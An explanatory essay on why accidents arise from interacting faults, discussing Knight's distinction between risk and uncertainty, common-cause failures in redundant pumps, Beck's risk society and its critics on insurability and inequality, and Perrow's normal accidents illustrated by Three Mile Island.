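# Unforeseeable hazards from interacting parts: risk society, normal accidents and their limits

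## When is a hazard unforeseeable?

Some accidents happen because two or more small faults interact in a way that nobody had foreseen. Suppose a dishwasher running overnight develops a short circuit. Its wiring smoulders and the kitchen's circuit breaker trips. With a working smoke alarm, this would be only a nuisance, because the alarm would wake somebody to put the fire out. But the alarm is on the same circuit, and its backup battery went flat in the spring. The flat battery would also be harmless if the mains stayed on. Together, the two faults let the fire burn without waking anyone, because the short circuit has cut off the alarm's only remaining source of power.

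Sociologists have argued since the 1980s about how avoidable such accidents are, and two accounts have shaped the debate. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck held that modern societies produce dangers through their industry and science that they cannot calculate. In *Normal accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow held that some technologies will inevitably have accidents because of the way their parts interact. Beck writes about whole societies, while Perrow writes about individual plants, ships and aircraft. Both rely on the idea that people could not have seen the harm coming, but that idea covers very different situations. A chemical reaction that no laboratory has yet observed is unforeseeable, but after a disaster managers sometimes also call a defect unforeseeable when their own engineers had reported it.

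### Hazards and systems

A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as a boiler under pressure or a submerged wreck. In ordinary speech, risk is the chance of that harm combined with how bad it would be.

The hazards that interested Beck and Perrow rarely come from a single machine. A power station needs turbines, but it also needs a crew, manuals, suppliers and inspectors. Together they form a socio-technical system, in which equipment, people, rules and organisations combine to do a job. Perrow sorts the components of such a system into six categories: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. By this classification, a misleading manual is a faulty component, just like a cracked valve.

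### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases in which people can measure the odds, and called the rest "uncertainty". People can calculate the odds for a perfect die. They can't do this for house fires, but an insurer with records of many buildings can tabulate what share of them burn. Knight also borrows the example of a champagne maker, who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows that a steady proportion will. The maker treats the loss as an ordinary expense, like labour or materials, and adds it to the price.

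Uncertainty begins when nobody can assemble such a group of like cases, because the situation is, in Knight's phrase, "in a high degree unique". The builder of the first plant of its kind may put a percentage on the chance of failure, but has no record of similar plants to base it on. Systems with many connections are often uncertain in this sense because, as *The social amplification of risk framework* points out, past experience offers little guidance to how they will behave.

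Both of these categories assume that somebody has thought of the outcome. Knight also recognized events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it hardly makes sense to call them errors of judgment, and he listed them among the things that make the future hard to judge. Later writers call this condition ignorance. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, defines it as knowing only some of the possible outcomes and not knowing how likely any of them is.

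A pumping station can illustrate risk, uncertainty and ignorance. An operator with decades of records on an old pump can estimate how often it will fail to start, so that failure is a risk. A pump of a new design presents uncertainty, because it may fail but nobody can say how often. If it has never occurred to anyone that a leak in the pump room could run down a cable duct into the control room, the operator is ignorant of that hazard. No estimate will include it, because a calculated probability of failure covers only the failures the analyst has listed.

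The boundaries between these conditions are less clear than their definitions suggest. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* discusses the work of the science-policy scholar Andy Stirling, who sorts the conditions by how much people know about the outcomes and how much about their likelihoods. Stirling also warns that new knowledge does not always reduce the unknown, because it can undermine what people thought was settled. Writers also use the terms differently. Beck uses "risk" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, according to *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, while Knight would not have counted Beck's incalculable risks as risks.

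### Why sound parts do not make a safe whole

An inspector who checks parts one at a time needs 100 checks for a system of 100 parts. But the system also contains 4,950 pairs of parts (100 × 99 ÷ 2) and 161,700 groups of three (100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6). At one hour per combination and 2,000 hours a year, the inspector would need about two and a half years to check the pairs and about 80 to check the groups of three. There are nearly four million groups of four, which would take close to 2,000 years.

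These figures measure the work of checking, not the number of dangers, since most parts of most systems never affect one another in a surprising way. Perrow himself holds that planned and visible interactions "overwhelmingly predominate in all systems", including the most complex. Designers therefore look closely at parts that share a pipe, a power supply or a step in the process, and skip the rest. This is sensible, but it fails when two parts have a connection that the drawings do not show.

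Perrow traces one such connection in his account of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*. On its way up the Mississippi near New Orleans, the ship grazed a submerged wreck, which cut a gash where a tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the warmth thinned it so it flowed faster. When enough had collected, it reached the seal around a shaft that ran through to the engine room. The oil leaked past the seal, evaporated in the heat of the engine room and formed an explosive gas, which a spark ignited. An inspector could have passed the tank, the pump room, the seal and the engines separately. The oil in that tank was linked to the engine room only because they were close together, not through the ship's operation.

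Backup equipment, such as a second pump that takes over if the first stops, is the usual defence against faults that nobody can predict in detail. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both fail together once in every million times (1,000 × 1,000).

The trouble is the word "independent". A common-cause failure is one event or shared part that disables several components that engineers had counted as separate, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that such failures can defeat the purpose of having spares. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, describes a simple way to put a number on the effect, the beta-factor model. It splits a component's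 probability of failure, Q, into two pieces. A fraction β of failures comes from a cause that takes out the whole group at once, and the remaining fraction, 1 − β, strikes one component alone:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 50 times in a million demands. Both pumps can also fail by coincidence, with probability (0.95 × 0.001)², or just under one in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, so a shared cause behind one failure in twenty makes the double failure about 50 times as frequent as the simple multiplication gave.

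A third identical pump barely helps:

| Identical pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 51 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 50 in a million |

The 5% is only an illustration. Real fractions vary by type of component, and the NRC's plant models use a more detailed method that estimates from past events how often exactly two, three or more members of a group fail together. According to the NRC handbook, the agency's database contains 341 of these joint failures from 1989 to 2021.

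Spares of a different make or design reduce the shared fraction, though not to zero. Nuclear plants may drive one auxiliary feedwater pump with an electric motor and another with a steam turbine, so that losing electricity does not stop both. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, however, the packing failed on both kinds of pump. The NRC nevertheless advises its analysts against modeling this link between the two kinds of pump, because there is too little data for a useful estimate, and asks them to treat it as an uncertainty in the result. Even a careful risk calculation therefore leaves some of Knight's uncertainty.

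Many of the shared causes are human. The NRC's categories include poor maintenance, faulty procedures and accidental actions, and a crew that sets one pump wrongly may well do the same to its twin. A shared cause rarely disables both pumps, so the second pump will normally pass its test even if the cause is present, and under the handbook, analysts should give no credit for a pass.

Adding ten spares to a system of 100 parts also raises the number of triples by a third, to 215,820. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that redundant components, engineers' main defence against common failures, had become the main source of them. The calculation above does not support so strong a claim, since two pumps are still better than one by a factor of about 20. But it does show that the benefit of a spare depends on what it shares with the original, which nobody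 can learn by examining the spare alone.

### Four meanings of "unforeseeable"

Strictly speaking, a hazard is unforeseeable if even diligent people could not have discovered it at the time, because the science did not exist or nobody had run such equipment for long enough. Better inspection cannot help against these hazards, but a design can help if it leaves slack between the parts and time for people to step in.

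People also call a hazard "unforeseeable" when it was knowable but nobody looked for it. The wreck that holed the tanker lay closer to the surface than the charts indicated, because somebody had measured its depth when the channel was deep and nobody had corrected the listing for the seasons when the river ran lower. People knew that rivers rise and fall, and an hour's work on an existing record would have exposed the error.

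Sometimes a person knew of the hazard but had no power to decide. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew had to work with a confusing map and misinterpreted reports from air traffic control. According to Perrow, the investigators found that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting programme. TWA had no such programme and did not foresee a danger that United already knew about. A national reporting system began the following year to share such warnings between airlines, and came to receive more than 4,000 reports annually.

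The remaining use of "unforeseeable" is the hardest to defend, because it covers hazards that the decision-makers knew about and did not act on. Perrow describes a crane that may one day drop its load on a boiler. The designers may have considered covering or moving the boiler, but left it where it was because the accident seemed so unlikely. Given the cost and the odds as they saw them, they were perhaps right to accept the risk. But if the load falls, they cannot claim to be surprised, because they had already considered that it might.

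One accident can fit several of these descriptions. In the tanker accident, anyone could have worked out the wreck's true depth, while whoever tied open the fire door through which the fire later spread presumably knew it was open. Calling the whole accident foreseeable or unforeseeable would hide this difference.

Hazards that nobody could have known about are especially hard to distinguish from those that nobody looked for. Perrow quotes an engineer on a failure at the engineer's own chemical plant, in a reformer, a unit that heats gas to change its composition. The start-up procedure was based on the assumption that a cut in fuel pressure would directly change the temperature of the gas leaving the unit. Over part of the range it does not, because surplus fuel passes through the burners without burning, so operators who watched only that temperature could easily misjudge the pressure.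 The engineer wrote that the failure would not have occurred if the staff had known beforehand what they had since learned. He blamed a lack of operating experience and an incomplete mechanical diagnosis. The staff could not have had that experience in advance, but somebody could have completed the diagnosis.

The number of combinations makes it even harder to say which hazards were foreseeable. An engineer could have checked any one of the 161,700 triples, but not all of them. Investigators know afterwards which one mattered, so it seems to them that someone missed something obvious. Perrow objects that only hindsight lets anyone say what the operators should have done. This objection is strong for operators, who may have minutes to act, but weaker for designers and regulators, who had years to shorten the list. A plea of ignorance is less convincing if evidence from before the accident,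 such as a near miss, a colleague's memo or the same failure at another plant, had already singled out the combination.

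## What did Ulrich Beck mean by a risk society, and was he right?

Ulrich Beck published *Risikogesellschaft* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. According to *Considering Risk*, by Burgess, Wardman and Mythen, it sold some 60,000 copies within five years, more than any earlier work of social science other than a textbook. Beck's central claim is that the main dangers facing rich societies now come from their own industry and science rather than from nature or poverty. A risk society is one that spends more and more of its effort debating these dangers and trying to prevent or manage them.

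The English translation, *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992), followed six years later. In its preface, Beck warns that he is trying to make out a future that is only beginning to take shape, not doing empirical research. He thought West Germany had begun to change by the early 1970s at the latest but was not yet a risk society.

### How success produces danger

Beck argues that as long as many people went hungry, politics was mostly about who should get how much, and people accepted some harmful side effects of industry because it helped them escape poverty. As hunger became less urgent in the welfare states of the West, people had less reason to accept these side effects, which kept growing along with industry. In his account, political conflict therefore shifts from how to share out wealth to how to avoid harm.

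This harm comes from industry working as intended, without any accident or operator error. Between 1951 and 1983, German farmers raised their use of artificial fertilizer from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare. Grain yields doubled, but potato yields rose by only 20 per cent, while the soil lost fertility and many wild plants and animals declined. Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues also feared that nitrate from the fertilizer would reach the deep groundwater years or decades later.

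Such harm crosses borders and generations. Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry, yet Beck reports that their forests were dying from other countries' emissions. The insecticide DDT had turned up in Antarctic penguins. A reactor accident can injure people born years later and far away.

People also cannot detect the newer dangers with their senses. Beck repeats a story that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century choked on its fumes before they could drown. Anyone could smell that the river was foul, but people cannot see or taste radioactivity or pesticide residues in milk, so they depend on experts to tell them whether they are in danger.

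The experts, in turn, have to make choices that no measurement can settle, such as how much exposure is acceptable. Beck quotes the same council's statement that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average". He replies that if two men have two apples and one eats both, they have eaten one each on average. The council added that children living near industrial sources sometimes had dangerous concentrations of lead.

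Finally, Beck criticizes the institutions meant to control these dangers. He says that reactor safety studies estimate only the risks that can be quantified, and that authorities keep licensing the chemicals they ought to restrict. He calls this situation reflexive modernization, meaning that industry and science increasingly have to deal with problems they created.

Burgess and colleagues' model case is BSE, the cattle disease that caused a crisis in Britain in the 1990s. Industrial farming appeared to have produced a new disease. The government, which had close ties to the farming industry, tended to deny that the disease could affect people, but it turned out that it could.

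### Organised irresponsibility

Beck argues that the search for someone to blame for contaminated soil goes in a circle, because "everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause". Farmers spread the chemicals, but European rules have pushed them into overproduction that depends on fertilizer. The chemical companies sell products that the authorities have licensed with scientific support, and neither the officials nor the scientists farm the land.

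Beck later called this organised irresponsibility. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he explains that businesses, scientists and politicians each have a share of the responsibility, but they produce the threat jointly and nobody has to answer for the whole.

Beck worked out this idea in a dispute with another German sociologist, Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann held that modern society consists of specialised systems, each of which can respond to a danger only in its own terms: the economy through prices, law through guilt, science through truth and politics through majorities. In Beck's telling, Luhmann concluded that environmental protesters were the real disturbance. Beck accepted much of Luhmann's description but argued that if no system can cope with a danger that all of them have produced, the fault lies with the way the systems are arranged, not with the protesters.

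The arrangement also lets people excuse a harm as a "latent side effect" that nobody saw or wanted, and that nobody could therefore have prevented. Sometimes the excuse is true. Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, recalls that chemists first proposed in 1974 that CFCs, cooling agents discovered about 45 years earlier, destroy the ozone layer. He says nobody could even have suspected this damage when the coolants were new.

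But Beck also says that the authorities could have banned or restricted toxic farm chemicals long ago. Officials knew about those chemicals and tolerated them, whereas CFCs were an unforeseeable hazard in the strict sense. Beck explains both cases by the same social order, so his theory does little to distinguish them, even though they call for different remedies. A stricter regulator could have dealt with the farm chemicals, but could not have acted on a reaction in the upper atmosphere that no chemist had yet proposed.

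### No place, no odds, no compensation

In the 2006 lecture, Beck says the risks of what he by then called world risk society have three features. He calls the first de-localisation, because neither the causes nor the consequences stay in one place. Climate change crosses borders, nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long that nobody can set a limit to its effects, and a financial crisis has such long chains of cause and effect that nobody can reliably say who caused it.

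Beck also considers these dangers incalculable. Nobody can put reliable odds on them, partly because research keeps raising questions scientists cannot yet answer, and partly because people disagree about what should count as harm.

The last feature is non-compensatibility. Industrial society could live with accidents as long as money could make up for the damage, as when a factory owner pays an injured worker. No payment can make up for an irreversible change in the climate. Beck follows the French scholar François Ewald in arguing that when compensation is impossible, precaution takes its place.

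Beck's general term for such dangers is manufactured uncertainty. *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties* distinguishes them from natural disasters, which people can attribute to God or nature, and from ordinary risks, for which an actuary can calculate a premium. Beck credits Knight and the economist John Maynard Keynes with seeing early on that some events have no calculable probability. He mainly adds a point about accountability. Knight's uncertainty covers the merchant who gambles on an untried product and will bear much of the loss if it fails, whereas in Beck's cases people's decisions create a danger for others who did not choose it and cannot opt out.

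### What insurers will and will not cover

Beck's claims about insurance are the easiest part of his theory to test. In *Risk Society* he says that nuclear plants are neither privately insured nor insurable, and he takes this as a sign that the established ways of calculating risk have broken down. The reasoning is attractive because insurers make money by accepting risks, so they are unlikely to refuse one out of hostility to the technology. Fackler, an actuary, similarly calls the availability of cover a good indicator of whether a risk is known.

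The attacks of 11 September 2001 at first seemed to confirm this. Insurers had sold policies against all perils for seven decades, as *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012) recounts, and now they changed the contracts to exclude terrorism. According to Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2005), the insurers argued that large-scale terrorism was too uncertain for the private sector to insure alone, and in October 2001 they asked every US state for permission to exclude it. In one case, insurers offered only $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year. Leaving aside interest and costs, that price would be fair if they expected a total loss about every 22 years. They probably set it more out of alarm than from any calculation of the odds.

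But the insurance market did not disappear. In *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, Ericson and Doyle (2004) conclude that their findings challenge many of Beck's claims about catastrophes and insurability. Insurers do make decisions under uncertainty, which can bring them windfall profits as well as catastrophic losses. These decisions can also cause sudden shortages of cover and leave some people unable to get any, so Ericson and Doyle see insurers as both a defence against uncertainty and a source of it. Their view of insurers as a source of uncertainty fits rather well with Beck's claim that the institutions that manage danger also produce it.

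Governments backed much of the terrorism cover that returned. RMS, a company that models catastrophes for insurers, credited a US federal scheme with spreading this cover. Britain has Pool Re, a partnership between the state and private insurers, and Germany has Extremus, a specialist insurer with state support. Most policies still didn't cover the worst kinds of attack. *Holes in the Safety Net*, published by Global Finance, cites an OECD study from the period, which said that insurers generally regarded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as uninsurable and excluded them from most policies.

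Nuclear liability has similar layers. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's operator buys private insurance up to a set amount, all US reactor operators share the next layer of damage, and the law caps their total liability. Radetzki and Radetzki find in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities* that governments in OECD countries regularly take over the top layer, explicitly or implicitly, and call this a subsidy. Fackler adds in *Society Risk* (2021) that private operators do not build or run nuclear plants if they are fully liable. Beck was therefore wrong to say that the plants have no private insurance, but right about the worst accidents. His later wording, that such dangers are "no longer insurable in their ultimate effects", is more accurate.

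A state guarantee does not refute Beck, because it is no evidence that anyone has calculated the risk. A government can promise to pay without knowing the odds, since it can raise taxes after the event. According to i-law, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, similarly argued a year after the 2001 attacks that society has to bear the ultimate uninsurable risk.

However, insurers may refuse to cover a danger even when they know the odds, so a refusal does not show that the danger is beyond calculation, as Beck's argument also requires. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses in different towns, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. It can expect about ten fires a year, and will see more than twenty only about once in 600 years. Now suppose the 10,000 houses all stand on one floodplain, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that destroys them all.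 The average loss is still ten houses a year, and the insurer knows the odds just as well. But it may refuse to cover the houses because they would all be lost together, and a single flood would use up 1,000 years of premiums.

Fackler's list of risks that are almost or partly uninsurable includes nuclear liability and software errors, but it also includes storm surges in the Netherlands, earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in Florida, none of which is a new product of industry. The test can also fail in the other direction. Insurers covered terrorism for seven decades under their all-perils policies, although hardly anyone had tried to price it. *Terrorism Losses and All* explains both their long willingness to cover it and their sudden withdrawal by the insurers' behaviour.

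Catastrophe bonds deal with the floodplain problem by spreading the loss among investors around the world instead of leaving it with one insurer. Investors lend money and receive interest, but if a specified disaster strikes, some or all of the sum they lent goes to pay the claims. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, places such devices between worries about what nobody can insure and "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity".

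Catastrophe bonds help less when the odds of a disaster are unknown, because investors still need some estimate of them to judge the interest rate. RMS described hurricane and earthquake bonds as a minor supplement to ordinary cover, and at the time nobody had issued a bond covering terrorism in the United States.

Experts have found ways to estimate risks even when there are few past cases. Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, traces these methods from US planning for nuclear attack in the late 1940s, through models of natural hazards, to the assessment of terrorism. Beck was therefore too quick to assume that risks can't be calculated without past cases. But these estimates cover only the scenarios that someone has listed, and the terrorism model that Global Finance describes contained 30.

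Uninsurability is therefore a poor guide to whether people can calculate a risk, but it is better evidence of organised irresponsibility. When an operator cannot get full insurance and the law caps its liability, other people bear part of the danger it creates, whether or not anyone knows the odds.

### Is smog democratic?

Beck's best-known sentence is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He meant that the rich are losing their private means of escaping risk. They can buy better food, but they are connected to the same water pipes as everyone else and breathe the same air. He did not mean that everyone is equally safe. On the page before, he says that wealth accumulates at the top and risks at the bottom, and that cheap housing near industrial centres exposes poorer families to the most pollution.

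Beck also expected a boomerang effect, in which harm comes back to those who cause it or profit from it. For example, farmers who overuse chemicals damage their own soil, and land loses value when somebody plans a power station next to it.

Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, disputes Beck's boomerang effect, replying that hazards rarely come back to harm the people who produce them. How well people can protect themselves still depends on money. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, poor residents, most of them African-American, had no transport out of the city. Mythen also quotes another critic, Scott, who argues that smog is as hierarchical as poverty "so long as some places are less smoggy than others".

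The historian Lawrence Culver makes a similar objection about climate change in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011). He notes that the government of Bavaria is already planning for changes in snowmelt and river flow, while a poor coastal country such as Bangladesh has far fewer resources to adapt.

Beck later conceded that risk is unequal. In his 2006 lecture he calls it the first law of world risk society that "catastrophic risk follows the poor", and he later described climate change as both hierarchical and democratic. The two descriptions are compatible if we distinguish exposure to a hazard from the ability to cope with it. A heatwave covers a whole city, but only some residents have air conditioning. This difference in ability to cope disappears only in a catastrophe that no one can escape, such as nuclear war, which Beck also discusses.

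Short of that, new dangers can widen existing gaps between rich and poor, as Beck himself acknowledged when he described how the well-off pay to avoid polluted food. If people with money move away from a contaminated district, rents there fall, and people who can afford nothing else move in. Mythen is more convincing here, although he too relies more on striking cases and other critics than on measurements of who is exposed to what.

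### How new is it, and how could anyone tell?

Culver doubts that the present is more of a risk society than the Cold War was, when many people feared that a nuclear exchange could destroy civilization at any moment and governments ran drills and drew up plans to evacuate cities. This objection changes the starting date of the risk society but not Beck's category, since nuclear arsenals are a manufactured danger and Beck himself says that the risks of modernization are as old as modernization. Beck's contrast between past hazards that people could smell and present ones that they cannot is weaker, because the stinking Thames of his story also carried cholera, which nobody could see or smell.

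Another historian in the same volume, Uwe Lübken, questions the line between natural and manufactured dangers. Floods are old, but much of their damage results from people building houses, factories and roads on floodplains. Insurance is also old, dating back to a fourteenth-century contract between Genoese maritime traders. Beck's distinction works best for extremes such as an earthquake in a desert or plutonium, but many real disasters lie in between.

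A more serious complaint is that the thesis is too vague to test. Mythen points out that Beck groups dangers with well-known odds together with purely hypothetical ones and treats the worst imaginable accident as typical of them all. Mythen also finds almost no evidence that fear of harm has replaced concern about jobs and income. Surveys and case studies do show public anxiety about nuclear technology, BSE and genetically modified food, but they cannot show such a change because they only record what people feared when the researchers asked.

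Beck adds to the difficulty by saying in the 2006 lecture that risk means the anticipation of catastrophe, and that it is therefore irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer than it used to be. If so, changes in accident rates would not count for or against his view.

Mythen later joined Burgess and Wardman in defending Beck. They attribute some of the hostility to "lazy misinterpretation" and say Beck was trying to make his colleagues see how much was changing, not to supply a finished theory for researchers to apply. They also argue that his later work on climate change answers the charge that he ignored evidence. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, adds that Beck clarified and refined his concept of risk after 1986.

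These are fair points about Beck's aims and definitions, but the comparison over time is still missing, so his claim that societies have entered a new era remains an interpretation. The narrower claim, that industry working normally can cause serious harm for which nobody is held accountable, has much better support.

### Risk for one person, danger for another

In *Risk Society* Beck uses "risk" and "danger" more or less interchangeably. Luhmann called possible harm a risk for the person whose decision may cause it and a danger for anyone else it may affect. The owner of a chemical plant who puts off replacing a valve to save money takes a risk. The family next door faces the same probability of an explosion and saves nothing, but for them it is a danger because the decision was the owner's.

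This helps to explain why people can keep arguing about safety even after they agree on the numbers. The owner may find odds of one in a million acceptable, while the neighbours ask why they should accept any risk at all.

Beck's best reply is that he later built the same contrast into his own theory. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* he says that every risk involves at least two people, one who decides and one who has to live with the consequences. He says the central conflict is over who has the power to shift hazards onto others. He goes further than Luhmann's definitions require, because he wants the people affected to have a say in the decision.

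The distinction is harder to apply when harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose one contractor lays a fuel pipe, and years later another runs a power cable beside it. Neither decided to put fuel next to a source of sparks. The workers on the site are clearly in danger, but it is hard to say who took the risk.

### A theory without moving parts

Beck does notice that things that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. He argues that limits for single pollutants cannot show that people are safe, because people take in many pollutants at once and these can interact, just as one medicine can cancel or amplify the effect of another. Someone who gets a fifth of the safe dose of a poison from each of ten foods has swallowed twice the safe dose, even though every food passed its test.

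But Beck uses the example to attack official assurances of safety, and does not ask which combinations are dangerous or how a disturbance spreads from one part of a system to another. When he writes about the interdependence of farms, companies and ministries, his point is that nobody can pick out a single culprit.

Beck's theory might help to explain how, after the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* struck a wreck on the Mississippi, the chartmakers, the owners and the crew could each have blamed somebody else. It does not explain how the oil got from the torn tank to the engine room. Nor does it help an engineer to compare two chemical plants with the same country, regulator and insurer when one has room between its units and time to shut them down and the other has neither.

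## What is a normal accident?

Charles Perrow's theory explains why one plant can be more dangerous than another under the same owner and the same laws. It began with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate this one. He published his analysis in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and three years later his book extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams.

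Perrow argued that several small failures, rather than any single fault, turned a routine breakdown into a partial meltdown by interacting in a way that nobody had anticipated. He called this a normal accident, or system accident, and held that such accidents are unavoidable in some systems.

### The first minutes at Three Mile Island

The plant used two loops of water. Water in the primary loop carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators. High pressure kept this water from boiling. In the steam generators, the heat boiled water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove the turbine. The secondary-loop water entering the steam generators, called feedwater, therefore also cooled the reactor.

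Just after four in the morning, the feedwater pumps of Unit 2 stopped. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, traces this to a false control signal, probably caused by a leak of about a cup of water. The turbine shut down within two seconds and the reactor a few seconds later. The chain reaction had stopped, but radioactive material in the core still gave off about 6 per cent as much heat as before, enough to damage the fuel if nothing carried it away. The crew could see the shutdown on their panels, and it was a familiar event. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* counts it as the unit's thirteenth shutdown from feedwater problems.

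Emergency pumps then started automatically, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was shut on each of the two backup lines. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator correctly noted that the emergency pumps were running. Two lights on the panel, one for each valve, could have alerted the crew to the closed valves, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Perrow points out that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that its staff expected to find one or two out of position at times. An operator discovered the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. Investigators later concluded that the delay distracted the crew but otherwise had little effect on the outcome.

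Meanwhile the water in the primary loop had grown hotter and expanded. A relief valve opened, as designed, to let off pressure. It sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam above the water normally absorbs surges. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open. Over the next two hours and twenty minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water escaped through it, roughly a third of the reactor's capacity.

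When a light on the panel went off, the crew believed that the valve had closed. The company had added this light after an earlier failure of the same valve, but no instrument showed the valve's actual position. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had moved.

The crew did have an indirect clue, because the drain pipe behind the valve heats up when hot water escapes. One of the plant's procedures treated a pipe temperature of 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. But the crew were used to readings close to 200°F because of a slow leak. The shift supervisor later recalled seeing about 230°F that morning, and he attributed this to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C).

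About two minutes into the accident, pressure in the primary loop had fallen so far that two large pumps automatically began to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This was the right response to a leak, but the crew did not know there was one, and the water level in the pressurizer kept rising. They had learned in training not to let that tank fill completely, because without its steam cushion a surge could break pipes. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument showed the water level in the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer and assumed the core was covered with water.

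About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the water level there kept rising, which reassured the crew even though the core was losing water.

Engineers had warned of this mistake, but their warnings had not reached the plant. More than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. At 6:22 someone closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. Perrow credits the idea to someone who had just arrived, but testimony conflicts about who suggested it. More than half of the core melted, but the containment building around the reactor held.

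Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crew. Perrow reports that the President's Commission called their actions the major cause, while consultants to the NRC blamed the equipment's design, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. He argues that cutting the water became an error only in retrospect, once people knew about the leak. His argument is convincing for the first five minutes, when the crew acted as they were trained to, but less so for the next two hours, when they also had to explain a hot drain pipe, an alarm for water in the bottom of the containment building and violently shaking coolant pumps. Perrow's best answer is that people who have settled on an explanation tend to fit new evidence to it. The shift supervisor's explanation of the drain-pipe temperature fits this pattern.

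### Parts, units, subsystems and systems

To compare accidents in different industries, Perrow divides a system into four levels. A part is the smallest component, such as a valve. Several parts make up a unit, such as a steam generator. Units make up a subsystem, such as the secondary loop with its pumps and pipes. Perhaps one or two dozen subsystems make up the system, in this case the whole plant.

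Perrow calls an event an incident if the damage stays within a part or unit, even if the plant has to shut down. If the damage reaches a subsystem or the whole system, he calls it an accident. The failure at Three Mile Island would probably have remained an incident if the crew had promptly closed the second valve behind the stuck one. Piccard notes that backup devices often sit at the boundary between units and subsystems, so whether an event becomes an accident often depends on whether these devices work.

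Perrow also distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more components fail in a sequence that people had anticipated, from system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way that people had not anticipated. Both kinds start with the failure of a part and can kill people. He excludes what he calls final accidents, such as a wing breaking off in flight, because operators can do nothing to change their course.

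These definitions depend on whether designers and trained operators had anticipated the interaction, not on whether they could have. The term "system accident" therefore covers both interactions that no one could have discovered and interactions that an engineer could have found by studying the drawings for an afternoon.

### Complex and linear interactions

In the definitions that HuffPost quotes from the book, an interaction is linear if it belongs to a familiar sequence of production or maintenance, or if it is easy to see, even if unplanned. If the crane dropped its load on a boiler, the interaction would be linear, because the operator can see what would happen. Complex interactions are unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected, and people either cannot see them or cannot immediately understand them.

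Some complex interactions are part of the design, but people use them so rarely that they forget them. Piccard retells a case from another reactor, where service workers opened a tap to get purified water for cleaning. The other valves were not yet in the right positions, so radioactive gas flowed through the pipes and out of the tap.

Interactive complexity is the tendency of a system's parts to interact in these ways. Perrow, in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, lists the conditions that encourage it and their opposites:

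| | Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Unrelated parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Connections | One component serves several others | Each connection has one purpose |
| Subsystems | Interconnected | Separate |
| Substitutes | Few | Easy to find |
| Feedback loops | Many, some unfamiliar | Few |
| Controls | Many, affecting one another | Separate, with one purpose each |
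| Information | Indirect | Direct |
| Knowledge of the process | Limited | Extensive |

The steam generators at Three Mile Island served both loops, so when they failed, the crew had to make sense of two sets of symptoms at once. Designers often create such connections to save money. A chemical plant, for example, may use waste heat from one process to warm another instead of burning extra fuel. Systems that transform materials are also harder to understand than those that assemble them, because operators cannot watch a reaction inside a vessel. Perrow says that in many transformation systems, people know what works but not always why it works.

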